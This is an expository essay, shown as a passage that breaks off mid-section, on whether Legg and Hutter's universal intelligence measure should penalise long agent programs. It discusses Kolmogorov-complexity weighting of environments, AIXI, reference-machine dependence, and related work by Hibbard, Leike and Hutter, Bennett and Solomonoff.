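# Whether a Universal Measure of Intelligence Should Penalise Complex Agents

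## What the universal intelligence measure scores, and the term some would add

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across every task that a computer could pose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a single scale for people, animals and machines. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they surveyed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and summarised them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. The result is a number, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), that any agent has in principle but nobody can compute exactly.

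The measure is still used as a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to explain what it would mean for one system to be far more intelligent than another, though they say they do not apply the score literally.

Υ depends only on what an agent does. It does not include the length of the agent's program, though some people think it should. Anyone who designs or relies on such a measure has to decide whether a long program should lower an agent's score, and the answer depends on details of the formula.

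### Agents, environments and reward

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The history is the full record of these exchanges up to a given moment.

In this measure, an agent is a rule, called a policy and usually written π, that maps each history to the next action or to probabilities over the possible next actions. The environment, written μ, is a rule that maps each history to probabilities for the next observation and reward. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines which actions are rewarded.

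Legg and Hutter's example is a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two coins, and before they land the player must guess whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If the coins are heavily biased, guessing 0 or 2 may be better, and a player can learn this by keeping count of past tosses.

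Comparing agents requires a single figure for success in a game that may never end. The usual method is to discount, which means multiplying each reward by a factor that is smaller for later rewards. Legg and Hutter reject this for their purpose because any fixed discount factor builds in an effective planning horizon, and for every horizon there is a task that requires a longer one. With a factor of 0.95 per step, for example, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.42 now, and the agent in effect plans only about 20 steps ahead. They instead limit the environments, requiring that the total reward each one gives over all time never exceed 1.

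The coin game meets this condition if a correct guess in round k earns a reward of 2^(−k), so 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 has an expected total reward of 1/2, and one that always guesses 0 has 1/4. This is only one possible reward schedule. Legg (2008) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that because the measure includes every schedule within the limit, its environments represent every possible preference between early and late rewards.

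The first quantity in the definition of Υ is V(π, μ), the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. It always lies between 0 and 1.

### Why simple environments count for more

The second part of the measure is a way to combine results from different environments. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can describe. A coin toss qualifies because a program can state the odds, even though it cannot predict the result. There are infinitely many such environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others.

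They weight environments using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but no examiner would accept 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has many hypotheses that fit what it has seen so far. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that favour simple hypotheses will score better on average.

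This requires a measure of simplicity, and they use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length, so most such strings have no program much shorter than themselves. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), a shorter account that came before the main paper, likewise defines the complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), as the length of the shortest program that computes μ. K(μ) measures how long a description the environment needs, not how difficult it is, so an environment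 with an intricate stream of observations can be complex and still trivially easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Replacing one reference machine with another changes K by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. Because both machines are universal computers, there is a program q, an interpreter, that makes the second machine imitate the first. Putting q in front of the shortest program for an object on the first machine gives a program that produces the same object on the second. The object's complexity on the second machine is therefore at most its complexity on the first plus the length of q. The same argument with another interpreter bounds the difference in the other direction.

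An additive constant in K becomes a multiplicative factor in the weights, though. If an environment's K differs by 10 bits between two machines, its weight differs by a factor of 1,024, so rankings of agents can depend on the machine.

The weight itself is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in the shortest description of an environment halves what it counts for. Multiply each environment's weight by the agent's expected reward there, add up over the whole set E of permitted environments, and the result is the universal intelligence of the policy:

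Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

Υ can be read as the reward an agent should expect from an environment drawn at random, where each extra bit of complexity halves the chance of being drawn. The reference machine must be of the "prefix" type, on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows, for a slightly different version that uses discounting, that every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1. This is because one environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, and another always gives full reward.

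### A toy calculation

To see how the sum behaves, suppose there are three environments whose shortest descriptions are 2, 4 and 8 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. (These do not add up to 1, but rescaling them would multiply every score by the same factor and change no ranking.) A specialist agent earns the full reward of 1 in the 8-bit environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.5 in all three.

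| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Adds to its Υ | Generalist's reward | Adds to its Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1250 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0313 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 0.0039 | 0.5 | 0.0020 |
| Total | | | 0.0039 | | 0.1582 |

The generalist scores about 40 times as high as the specialist. Nearly four fifths of its total comes from the 2-bit environment, and forgetting everything it knew about the 8-bit one would lower its score by little more than 1%. The specialist already has the highest score it can get, which the generalist could match with an average reward of only about 0.012.

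Legg found the same pattern in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which excels at chess, a fairly complex environment, and fails elsewhere. He reckons it scores below an agent that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111…, because those sequences have much shorter programs than chess does. He concedes that this is counterintuitive.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way to compare agents, makes the point more generally: almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the simpler ones almost completely determines Υ. The first claim is certain, since only finitely many programs are 100 bits or shorter. The second depends on the reference machine. Each environment above 100 bits has negligible weight, but there are infinitely many of them, and their combined weight may not be negligible. Because the total weight of all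 environments is finite, the share above some length must be negligible, but the definition doesn't guarantee that 100 bits is long enough.

### One policy, many programs

V(π, μ) depends on the actions the policy selects, and K(μ) is a property of the environment. Nothing in the formula refers to the agent's internal workings, so two agents that would act alike after every possible history must have the same Υ.

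A policy is a complete specification of what an agent does after each history. A program is code that carries out a policy, and many different programs can carry out the same one.

One policy for the coin game is to guess whichever number of heads has come up most often so far, or 1 if there is a tie, for the first twenty rounds, and always guess 1 after that. A few lines of code can do this by keeping three running counts. So can a lookup table, which is a program that stores a response for every history it may meet. The table needs one entry for the first guess, three for the second (one for each possible result of the first toss), nine for the third, and so on up to the twentieth, for a total of about 1.74 billion entries, or some 436 megabytes at two bits each. The counting program and the table make the same guess every time, in this game and in any other with the same inputs and outputs,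 so their Υ is identical.

Legg and Hutter accepted this consequence. They write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

An agent's complexity can mean either of two lengths. The first is the Kolmogorov complexity of its policy, the length of the shortest program that behaves as the agent does. The second is its stored length, the number of bits in the program it runs. The two may be close for the counting program, but they differ by billions of bits for the table. The few lines of code that count tosses also describe the table's behaviour, so the table's policy has low Kolmogorov complexity.

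An agent's stored length can never fall below K, but it can exceed K by any amount. For example, a programmer can attach a gigabyte of unused data to any agent without changing its actions. K itself can also be large. If someone filled in the table's 1.74 billion entries by rolling dice, the resulting policy would almost certainly have no description much shorter than the table.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from the online community that studies the structure of agents, considers lookup tables whose function a short program can also compute. With enough entries, such a table needs a longer program than code that computes the function directly. Efficient encoding shrinks the table, but even with the best possible code for its entries, the table still grows as entries are added.

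Stored length can be measured as the size of a file, but K is incomputable. Any working program sets an upper limit on K, but no general method can rule out a shorter one. Υ is also incomputable, because each of its weights contains a K.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks under what conditions a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Good performance alone cannot show that a system is built like an agent, according to *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, because every finite environment has a finite lookup table that does well in it.

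### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Υ is an average over environments, and the policy that maximises it is AIXI, an idealised agent. Hutter defined AIXI first, and he and Legg later derived Υ from the theory of AIXI.

AIXI first gives every computable environment a prior probability that halves with each bit of complexity. As the history grows, it drops or downgrades the environments that fit badly. At each step it weighs all the futures that might follow from each available action by their current probability, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg notes that the original AIXI used discounting, and that removing the discount and restricting AIXI to environments with limited total reward makes it the maximiser of Υ. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as optimal in the weighted average, which no other agent can beat, but it does not do best in every environment.

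AIXI is incomputable, so no program of any length can carry out its policy. But programs can get arbitrarily close to its score, and how they do so matters to the argument about length. Leike and Hutter put AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a lookup table and let the agent do anything afterwards. In their discounted version of the measure, rewards after step k count for very little when k is large, so the table scores almost as high as AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.95, a table that covers 100 steps is within 0.006 of the maximum.

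Even if the agent received only one of two possible signals at each step, a table for 100 steps would need more than 10^30 entries. Nobody could build it, and no general procedure could fill it in, because AIXI is incomputable. But the table is still finite and specifies a definite policy, and it scores higher than nearly anything anyone could build.

### A price per bit

The simplest way to make length matter is to subtract it. Let p be a program, ℓ(p) its stored length in bits, π the policy that it carries out, and λ (lambda) a price per bit that the designer of the measure chooses. The revised score is

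Υ(π) − λ × ℓ(p).

A complexity penalty is any term that lowers an agent's score because its program is long. Penalties can take forms other than subtraction, but subtraction is enough to show what a penalty changes.

Suppose that in the toy case the generalist's program is 2,000 bits long and the specialist's is 500. Without a length penalty, the generalist leads by about 0.154. With a penalty of 0.00005 per bit, the generalist loses 0.1 and the specialist loses 0.025, so the generalist still leads. Doubling the penalty almost eliminates its lead. At 0.000103 per bit the ranking flips, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

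The penalty also gives any program longer than 1/λ bits a negative score, however well it performs, because Υ is always below 1. At one millionth per bit, the limit is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and the 436-megabyte table for the coin game would score thousands of points below zero. AIXI is no longer the ideal agent, because it has no program whose length can be penalised. Some finite program scores highest instead, because only finitely many programs are short enough to avoid a negative score.

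Penalising stored length also turns Υ from a score for policies into a score for programs, because the counting program and the table then get different scores for the same behaviour. Penalising the policy's K instead would keep it a score for policies, but would deduct the same amount from both programs. A designer who wants the table to score lower because of its size therefore has to penalise stored length.

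Legg and Hutter judged that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable fact about the world, the definition does not need to mention them. If they are not, it would be odd to deny that a vastly more powerful computer was intelligent merely because it used a lot of resources. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate quantity, though they call getting the most intelligence from a given amount of computation a key goal of AI research.

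Their remarks concern computing resources broadly and do not examine a penalty for program length. The argument against such a penalty is that Υ already favours simplicity through its weights on environments, so also penalising the agent's own length counts simplicity twice. The argument for it is that without some such penalty, a giant table of stored answers scores exactly as well as an algorithm that works the answers out, and a measure of intelligence should distinguish them.

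## How weighting tasks by simplicity shapes an agent's score

Simplicity can affect an agent's score in three ways. The designer of the measure can give simple environments more weight, as Legg and Hutter do in their measure Υ with the factor 2^(−K(μ)). The agent can favour simple explanations of what it has observed, which affects its actions and so its rewards. The designer can also subtract a penalty for the length of the agent's program, which Υ does not do.

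An agent's program can be short or long regardless of whether the agent favours simple explanations. An agent that always presses the same button has a very short program but uses no explanations, while an agent with gigabytes of code may still act on the simplest pattern that fits its history. Before adding a penalty for program length, a designer needs to know how the task weights already affect an agent's score and how well anyone has justified them.

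### Rewarding agents for using Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter chose their weights so that agents would gain, on average, from using Occam's razor. They consider using it well part of intelligence because intelligence tests already reward it. They cite number series such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and Raven's progressive matrices, a common test in which people continue a series of shapes by finding the simplest pattern that explains it.

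The number puzzle shows how the weights produce this effect. Suppose two environments both show 2, 4, 6, 8 and then reward the correct next number, which is 10 in one and the polynomial's 58 in the other. If the polynomial version needs a program 20 bits longer, its weight is about a million times smaller. An agent that answers 10 earns only the heavily weighted reward, and an agent that answers 58 earns only the other. Neither agent's score depends on the length of its own program, so the one that answers 10 would score the same with ten lines of code or ten million.

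Following Occam's razor can sometimes harm an agent. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the 13th note any sensible player says yes, but this questioner shoots anyone who does so for that note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter maintain that yes was still the intelligent answer. Υ includes games like this one, but the same game without the shooting presumably has a shorter description and so gets more weight.

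Agents that use Occam's razor score well because the measure's designer gave simple environments the most weight, so a high score (Υ) is not evidence that the real world favours simple explanations.

### Complexity or difficulty

K(μ) measures an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard, the complex environment that always gives full reward is extremely easy, because even the simplest agent succeeds in it. A designer who thinks of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, as people often do, might therefore prefer to weight tasks by difficulty.

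They weight by complexity anyway because they take a hypothesis to be a model of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward. An agent with a wrong model can still do well in the environment that always gives reward, but Occam's razor compares models by their own complexity, not by the complexity of the behaviour that would earn the reward. For agents to gain from using the razor, the weights have to depend on the complexity of the environment. Including the environment that always gives reward does no harm, since it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

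Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, questions the analogy with Occam's razor. The razor is a reason to prefer short programs when an agent uses them to explain its observations, but Υ uses programs as the environments that test the agent. Longer programs make harder tests, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard also gives two considerations in favour of giving simpler environments more weight. Because there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, the weights must approach zero as complexity grows. Short programs also occur more often in random strings of bits, which matters to anyone who wants to weight environments by how likely they are to occur.

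A measure built on difficulty is possible, though. Hernández-Orallo's *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) starts from the C-test, in which people continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j (answer m) has difficulty 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (answer g, because two sequences alternate) has difficulty 12. These numbers come from the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, with an allowance for running time. In preliminary experiments, people's success was related both to these difficulties and to their IQ scores. The program that generates a sequence is both the task and the solution, so one length describes both, but in an interactive environment the task and its solution can have very different lengths.

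Hernández-Orallo therefore defines the difficulty of an environment as the length of the shortest program that does acceptably well in it. If p is a program, ℓ(p) its length and π the policy it carries out, then

difficulty(μ) = the smallest ℓ(p) for which V(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the tester chooses the tolerance ε. The always-paying environment has almost the lowest possible difficulty, and an environment that never pays has infinite difficulty.

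For each level of difficulty, the tester finds the weighted share of tasks on which the agent does acceptably well, then adds up these shares to get the agent's score. Simpler environments still count for more within each level. But the levels can all have equal weight without the total becoming infinite, because a task's difficulty is by definition no greater than the length of any program that does acceptably well on it. An 80-bit program, for example, cannot succeed at a task whose difficulty is above 80.

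With equal weights, a length penalty would mark agents down for bits they need to solve hard tasks. An agent can gain at most one point from each level, and only from levels no higher than the length of the shortest program for its policy, so a high score requires a policy that no short program can carry out. Padding the program with unused code doesn't help, because only the shortest version matters.

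Finding the shortest acceptable program for each task takes a lot of computation. Shane Legg and Joel Veness, who built a test based on Υ, noted that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than 2 trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo replies that testers can do this work in advance, much as psychologists put most of their effort into choosing good questions before the test. His measure still depends on the reference machine because it keeps the weights 2^(−K(μ)) within each level.

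### How much depends on the reference machine

Hibbard points out that, on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. This is because the weights have a finite sum and the total reward in any environment is at most 1.

The claim that a few very simple tasks determine Υ is much closer to the truth on some machines than on others. Hernández-Orallo considers programs written in characters of a fixed size, with one character reserved to mark the end. If every such program described a different environment, about half the weight would fall on programs of 44 bits or fewer with 4-bit characters, while with 12-bit characters half would fall on programs longer than 34,000 bits.

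A machine can also concentrate the weight on a single environment. Hibbard proves that for any environment μ and any ε above 0, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score lies between V(π, μ)/2 and V(π, μ)/2 + ε. If μ is chess, for example, the one-bit program "1" runs chess on the new machine. A program that begins with ten zeros runs whatever follows on the old machine, and all other programs do nothing. The new machine is still universal because it can run everything the old one could, using programs ten bits longer. Chess has a weight of 1/2, and everything else together has less than a thousandth. Deep Blue, which Legg ranked below an agent that can only predict 0000… and 1111…, would score about half its chess reward, while the simple predictor would score close to zero.

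Leike and Hutter prove more general results. They work with mixtures, written ξ (xi), which are weighted averages of all the environments in their class, with some positive weight on every one. A change of reference machine changes the mixture. Each mixture has its own intelligence score and its own AIXI, the policy that maximises that score. For every ε above 0:

- Given the AIXI for any mixture ξ, there is another mixture ξ′ under which that AIXI scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
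- Given any mixture ξ, there is another mixture ξ′ whose AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score under ξ.
- Given any computable policy, there is a mixture under which it scores within ε of the highest possible score.

The last result covers even the policy of doing nothing.

To prove the first, let a be the first action that AIXI takes under ξ. Define an environment ν (nu) that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with a, and 1 forever if it starts with anything else. Then let ξ′ be (1 − ε) × ν + ε × ξ. With ε = 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01 under ξ′ because it gets no reward from ν, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. The proof depends only on AIXI's first action, so it also works against any agent whose first action is predictable.

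The other two results use what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. They pick a computable policy π and define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new mixture gives this environment weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2. An agent that follows π sees the same things in both cases, so it never gets evidence against the punishing environment. AIXI with this prior follows π as long as π's expected future reward under ξ stays above ε.

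Leike and Hutter show that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, so agents cannot be ranked by this rule, which uses no weights. If two policies choose different actions after some history, there is a computable environment that produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for one policy's action and 0 forever for the other's. Each policy therefore does better than the other in some environment, and ranking them requires a choice of weights to set how much each environment counts.

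It isn't clear how much this should worry someone who would never choose such a contrived machine. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple reference machines. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, but they don't prove it. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but ruling such machines out is hard. One proposal is to require short programs that translate between a candidate machine and an agreed one in both directions. With a dogmatic prior, running the old machine's programs on the new one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits when ε is 0.01. Translating in the other direction takes a longer program, but the part that depends on π is only as long as the shortest description of π. A limit on translation length would therefore exclude complicated dogmas more readily than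 simple ones such as "do nothing". Someone would still have to choose the agreed machine, and that choice would also affect any penalty on the agent's program.

### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Even when the machine is agreed on, a critic can ask why simple environments should count for more. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) put this question to Legg and Hutter in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people differ enormously in what they mean by it. They also know of no sound basis for thinking a simple environment or hypothesis more probable than a complex one. In their view, science finds simplicity and complexity together, since particles make up galaxies and individuals make up nations. They also ask why scientists should settle on one hypothesis when they could make predictions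 under every plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence.

The last complaint applies to the razor as Legg and Hutter state it in words, but not to Υ, which averages over all the environments. The complaint of vagueness is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, though that choice remains open. The lack of a sound basis is the serious problem.

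One reply is that a useful measure has to favour some environments. Hibbard shows this for environments that have a finite number of internal states and never return to an earlier state. If all such environments of a given size have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is because for any environment that gives a particular reward at a particular point, there is another that is identical except that it gives a different reward there. The agent behaves the same way in both up to that point, so the past carries no information about the future, and each reward comes up equally often over the whole set, whatever the agent does.

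The weights must therefore favour environments in which an agent can learn from experience, but they need not halve with each extra bit. Keeping the total finite requires the weights to approach zero eventually, but it doesn't determine how fast, or whether a 2-bit environment should count for more than a 20-bit one. Hibbard suggests writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world, and setting minimum and maximum program lengths so that no single environment dominates.

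Another reply defends simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. Dominitz and Manski quote the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who in 2025 gave a "means-ends" argument from statistical learning theory. Such arguments count hypotheses. A hypothesis that is wrong in 10% of cases has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of fitting 100 random examples perfectly. There are only about 1,000 hypotheses of 10 bits, so the chance that at least one this bad fits all the examples is below 3%. There are about a billion hypotheses of 30 bits, so thousands of bad ones could fit by luck. A learner with limited data can therefore put more trust in a good fit if the hypothesis comes from a small set chosen in advance. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* similarly defends learning procedures that search for short hypotheses as a pragmatic basis for practical algorithms.

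The counting argument supports an agent's preference for simple hypotheses, but not the weights on environments. It works whatever the true environment is like, as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and it gives no reason to think that simple environments are more common. Legg and Hutter's weights are easier to defend as part of a definition. If they are only defining which behaviour deserves to be called intelligent, they need agreement that using Occam's razor is intelligent, but they need not claim that the world is simple. Anyone who uses Υ to predict how well a system will perform in the real world needs that claim, and then Dominitz and Manski's objection holds.

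Other critics doubt that length is the right criterion. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, a forum post, discusses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that also gives shorter programs more weight. The post objects that the method considers only a hypothesis's syntax, which is easy to measure, and not its claims about the world, which are what matter.

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes an alternative that does depend on what a hypothesis says. He calls a hypothesis weak if it rules out little. His example of a short statement that is not weak is "all things are blue crabs".

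In Bennett's formal version, there is a finite vocabulary of basic facts, and a hypothesis is a set of facts that can be true together. Its description length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of possible statements that contain it. One of his examples has six possible outcomes. The hypothesis "z" allows two of them, and "j and k" allows those two and two more. Both fit the examples seen so far. "z" is shorter, but "j and k" is weaker. If one of the two extra outcomes later turns out to be correct, only "j and k" will still fit. Bennett proves that if all tasks in this framework are equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the examples is necessary and sufficient to maximise the chance that it generalises to a larger task.

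Bennett also ran an experiment with binary addition and multiplication. Each task had 16 strings of 8 bits, 4 of input followed by 4 of output. The program deleted the bit at one position from every string, and a hypothesis had to restore it. In each trial the program drew between 4 and 14 of the strings as examples and found both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. A hypothesis succeeded only if it reproduced all 16 strings. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

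| Operation | Examples | Success rate, weakest hypothesis | Success rate, shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett summarises this as a success rate 1.1 to 5 times as high for the weakest hypothesis. Both ends of that range are uncertain. The difference between 11% and 10% is well within the margin of error, and the factor of 5 comes from about a dozen successes against two or three. The results with 14 examples are much more reliable, since the 95% confidence intervals are far apart for both operations, but the experiment covers only two small arithmetic tasks.

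The theorem also depends on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Legg and Hutter's weights are far from equal, and under them AIXI, which favours simple environments, is optimal by construction. The two sides disagree about which tasks an agent should expect, and neither proof shows which tasks those are. Bennett's assumption is not neutral either. He spreads probability evenly over tasks as his framework defines them, whereas Hibbard spreads it evenly over finite machines and finds that no agent does better than any other.

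Bennett's description length also differs from Kolmogorov complexity, because it counts the facts in a logical formula rather than the bits in a program. He avoided Kolmogorov complexity deliberately. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) blames Leike and Hutter's results on the interpreter between AIXI's program and the world, and builds a framework without one. But his framework needs a vocabulary, and he acknowledges that a finite vocabulary restricts which tasks and hypotheses can exist. Choosing the vocabulary raises much the same problem as choosing the reference machine. In his experiment, the shortest hypothesis that fits the data is a poor guide to new cases. A designer who wants to penalise length because short programs generalise better would therefore need evidence that they do.

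## Testing the claim that a length penalty counts simplicity twice

Nobody seems to have published the double-counting argument in full. The closest published statement is Legg and Hutter's claim that resource limits in a definition of intelligence are "either superfluous, or wrong". They were answering people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, and the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

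The objection that a length penalty is superfluous is separate from the objection that it is wrong. The rat with human-level ability supports the second. A penalty for brain size would rank the rat above the human, and a penalty for program length would rank the shorter of two programs that behave identically above the longer. Whether that is absurd is a matter of intuition, and many people's intuition changes when the longer program is a giant lookup table. Anyone convinced by the rat example will reject a length penalty even if Υ does not already penalise length, so the example has no bearing on whether the penalty counts simplicity twice.

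"Superfluous" is closer to double counting, but Legg and Hutter applied the word to limits, not penalties. A penalty per bit can reverse a ranking, as it did for the generalist and the specialist in the toy calculation, whereas a limit that every real machine already falls within changes no ranking. To show that the penalty is superfluous, someone would have to show that a long program already lowers an agent's Υ, which Legg and Hutter don't claim. Their closest remark is that Υ doesn't measure how much computation an agent uses but does test how quickly it learns from past data.

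We can build a stronger argument from these remarks, though they don't contain it. Υ gives simple tasks the most weight, and simple tasks have short solutions, so agents earn most of their score on tasks that a short program can solve. Agents also have to learn whatever they don't know, and they make more mistakes learning complicated facts, which lowers their reward. Complexity therefore already lowers an agent's score, and a penalty on program length lowers it again for the same reason. The claims about solutions and learning rest on different mathematics, and one is much better supported than the other.

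### Simple tasks have short solutions

An agent that already knows its environment can find good actions by brute force. Legg's thesis describes how. The agent searches through possible futures as AIXI does, but it uses the known environment μ where AIXI averages over all environments. A program for this agent needs a search routine, which is the same for every environment, and a description of μ. If the programmer uses the shortest description, then

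K(near-optimal policy for μ) ≤ K(μ) + c,

where the constant c covers the search routine, the discount factor and the accuracy required.

Discounting keeps the search finite, because the agent can ignore rewards beyond a fixed horizon, such as 100 steps. With two actions and two possible signals at each step, there are about 10^60 futures to examine, but the length of this search doesn't raise the agent's K, which doesn't count running time.

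The original Υ has no discount, so an environment may deliver its reward later than any horizon the programmer chose. The programmer can solve this problem with about 7 extra bits, which store the highest expected reward available in μ, rounded to the nearest hundredth. The program then tries longer and longer horizons until it finds a plan whose expected reward is within about a hundredth of the stored value.

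In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves the equivalent result for predicting a sequence of bits. If a program generates the sequence, a predictor can count the bits it has seen, run that program until it produces the next bit, and output that bit. The predictor is longer than the program by only a constant.

A task that only long programs can solve must therefore have a long description. If c is 500 bits, any task that needs a 2,000-bit policy has a complexity of at least 1,500 bits, and so a weight of at most 2^(−1500). The combined weight of all such tasks also approaches zero as the required length grows, though it does not necessarily halve with each extra bit.

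The bound works in only one direction, because a complex environment can have a simple solution. Legg's example is a long string of random bits followed by zeros forever. The sequence can be arbitrarily complex, but a predictor that always answers 0 makes no mistakes after the random bits end. Legg also proves that for every n there are sequences of complexity about n that no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn, so a specialist in one of these has to store nearly all the information in its environment.

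Those specialists offer the best case for double counting through the weights. Suppose an environment has a complexity of 1,000 bits and a specialist stores its whole description. The specialist's reward there has a weight of only 2^(−1000), and a length penalty would then penalise it for the same 1,000 bits. But the small weight applies to every agent's reward in that environment, whatever the length of the agent's program, so it does not penalise the specialist for being long. Storing the description also does not reduce the specialist's reward in any other environment. If the description is added to a second agent whose behaviour is otherwise unchanged, that agent's Υ can only stay the same or rise.

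The weights favour tasks that short programs can solve, but a long program that solves those tasks scores just as well as a short one. Similarly, an exam made up mostly of easy questions doesn't mark candidates down for knowing more than they need.

### What an agent pays to learn

The claim about learning starts from a theorem that Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction, proved in 1978. His predictor averages over all computable probability distributions for a sequence of bits, giving each one a weight of 2^(−K). At every step, compare its probability that the next bit is 0 with the true probability under the unknown distribution μ, and square the difference. As Legg presents the theorem, the expected total of these squared errors over an infinite sequence is

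at most (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ).

If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, the total is below 35. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor can be off by that much at most about 3,500 times, however long the sequence continues.

The proof uses the fact that μ is one of the distributions in the average. Because its weight is 2^(−K(μ)), the average gives any string of bits at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The predictor's total loss, measured in bits, is therefore at most K(μ) more than that of a predictor that uses μ from the start. A general inequality then turns this bound into the bound on squared errors.

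The learner doesn't need a stored description of its environment, but without one it makes early mistakes. The most it can lose through them depends on K(μ), which also sets the environment's weight in Υ. These losses are a much better basis for the double-counting argument, because here the agent does lose something for each bit it has to acquire.

In Υ, however, the loss is in reward, and a bit of missing information doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of reward. Legg repeats an example of Hutter's in which an agent must choose irreversibly between two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward and the other to none ever again. An agent that lacks the single bit of information identifying the right door may lose everything. In the environment that always gives full reward, an agent could lack a million bits and lose nothing. Because the loss depends on how much reward the missing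 information would have secured, Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors doesn't carry over to rewards. The loss from having to learn can be compared with the length of a program only if both are measured in bits.

### Two ways to pay for a coin's bias

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two codes that measure learning in bits. Alice wants to send Bob a list of labels in as few bits as possible, and Bob already has the corresponding inputs.

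With a two-part code, Alice first sends a model and then sends the labels, using the model's predictions to shorten them. She pays for both:

total = bits for the model + bits for the labels given the model.

With a prequential code, Alice sends Bob the labels without ever sending a model. They start with identical copies of an untrained model. Alice encodes the first label using the model's prediction, Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it in the same way before moving on to the second. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand, so more surprising labels take more bits. Once Bob has all the labels, he can train the final model himself.

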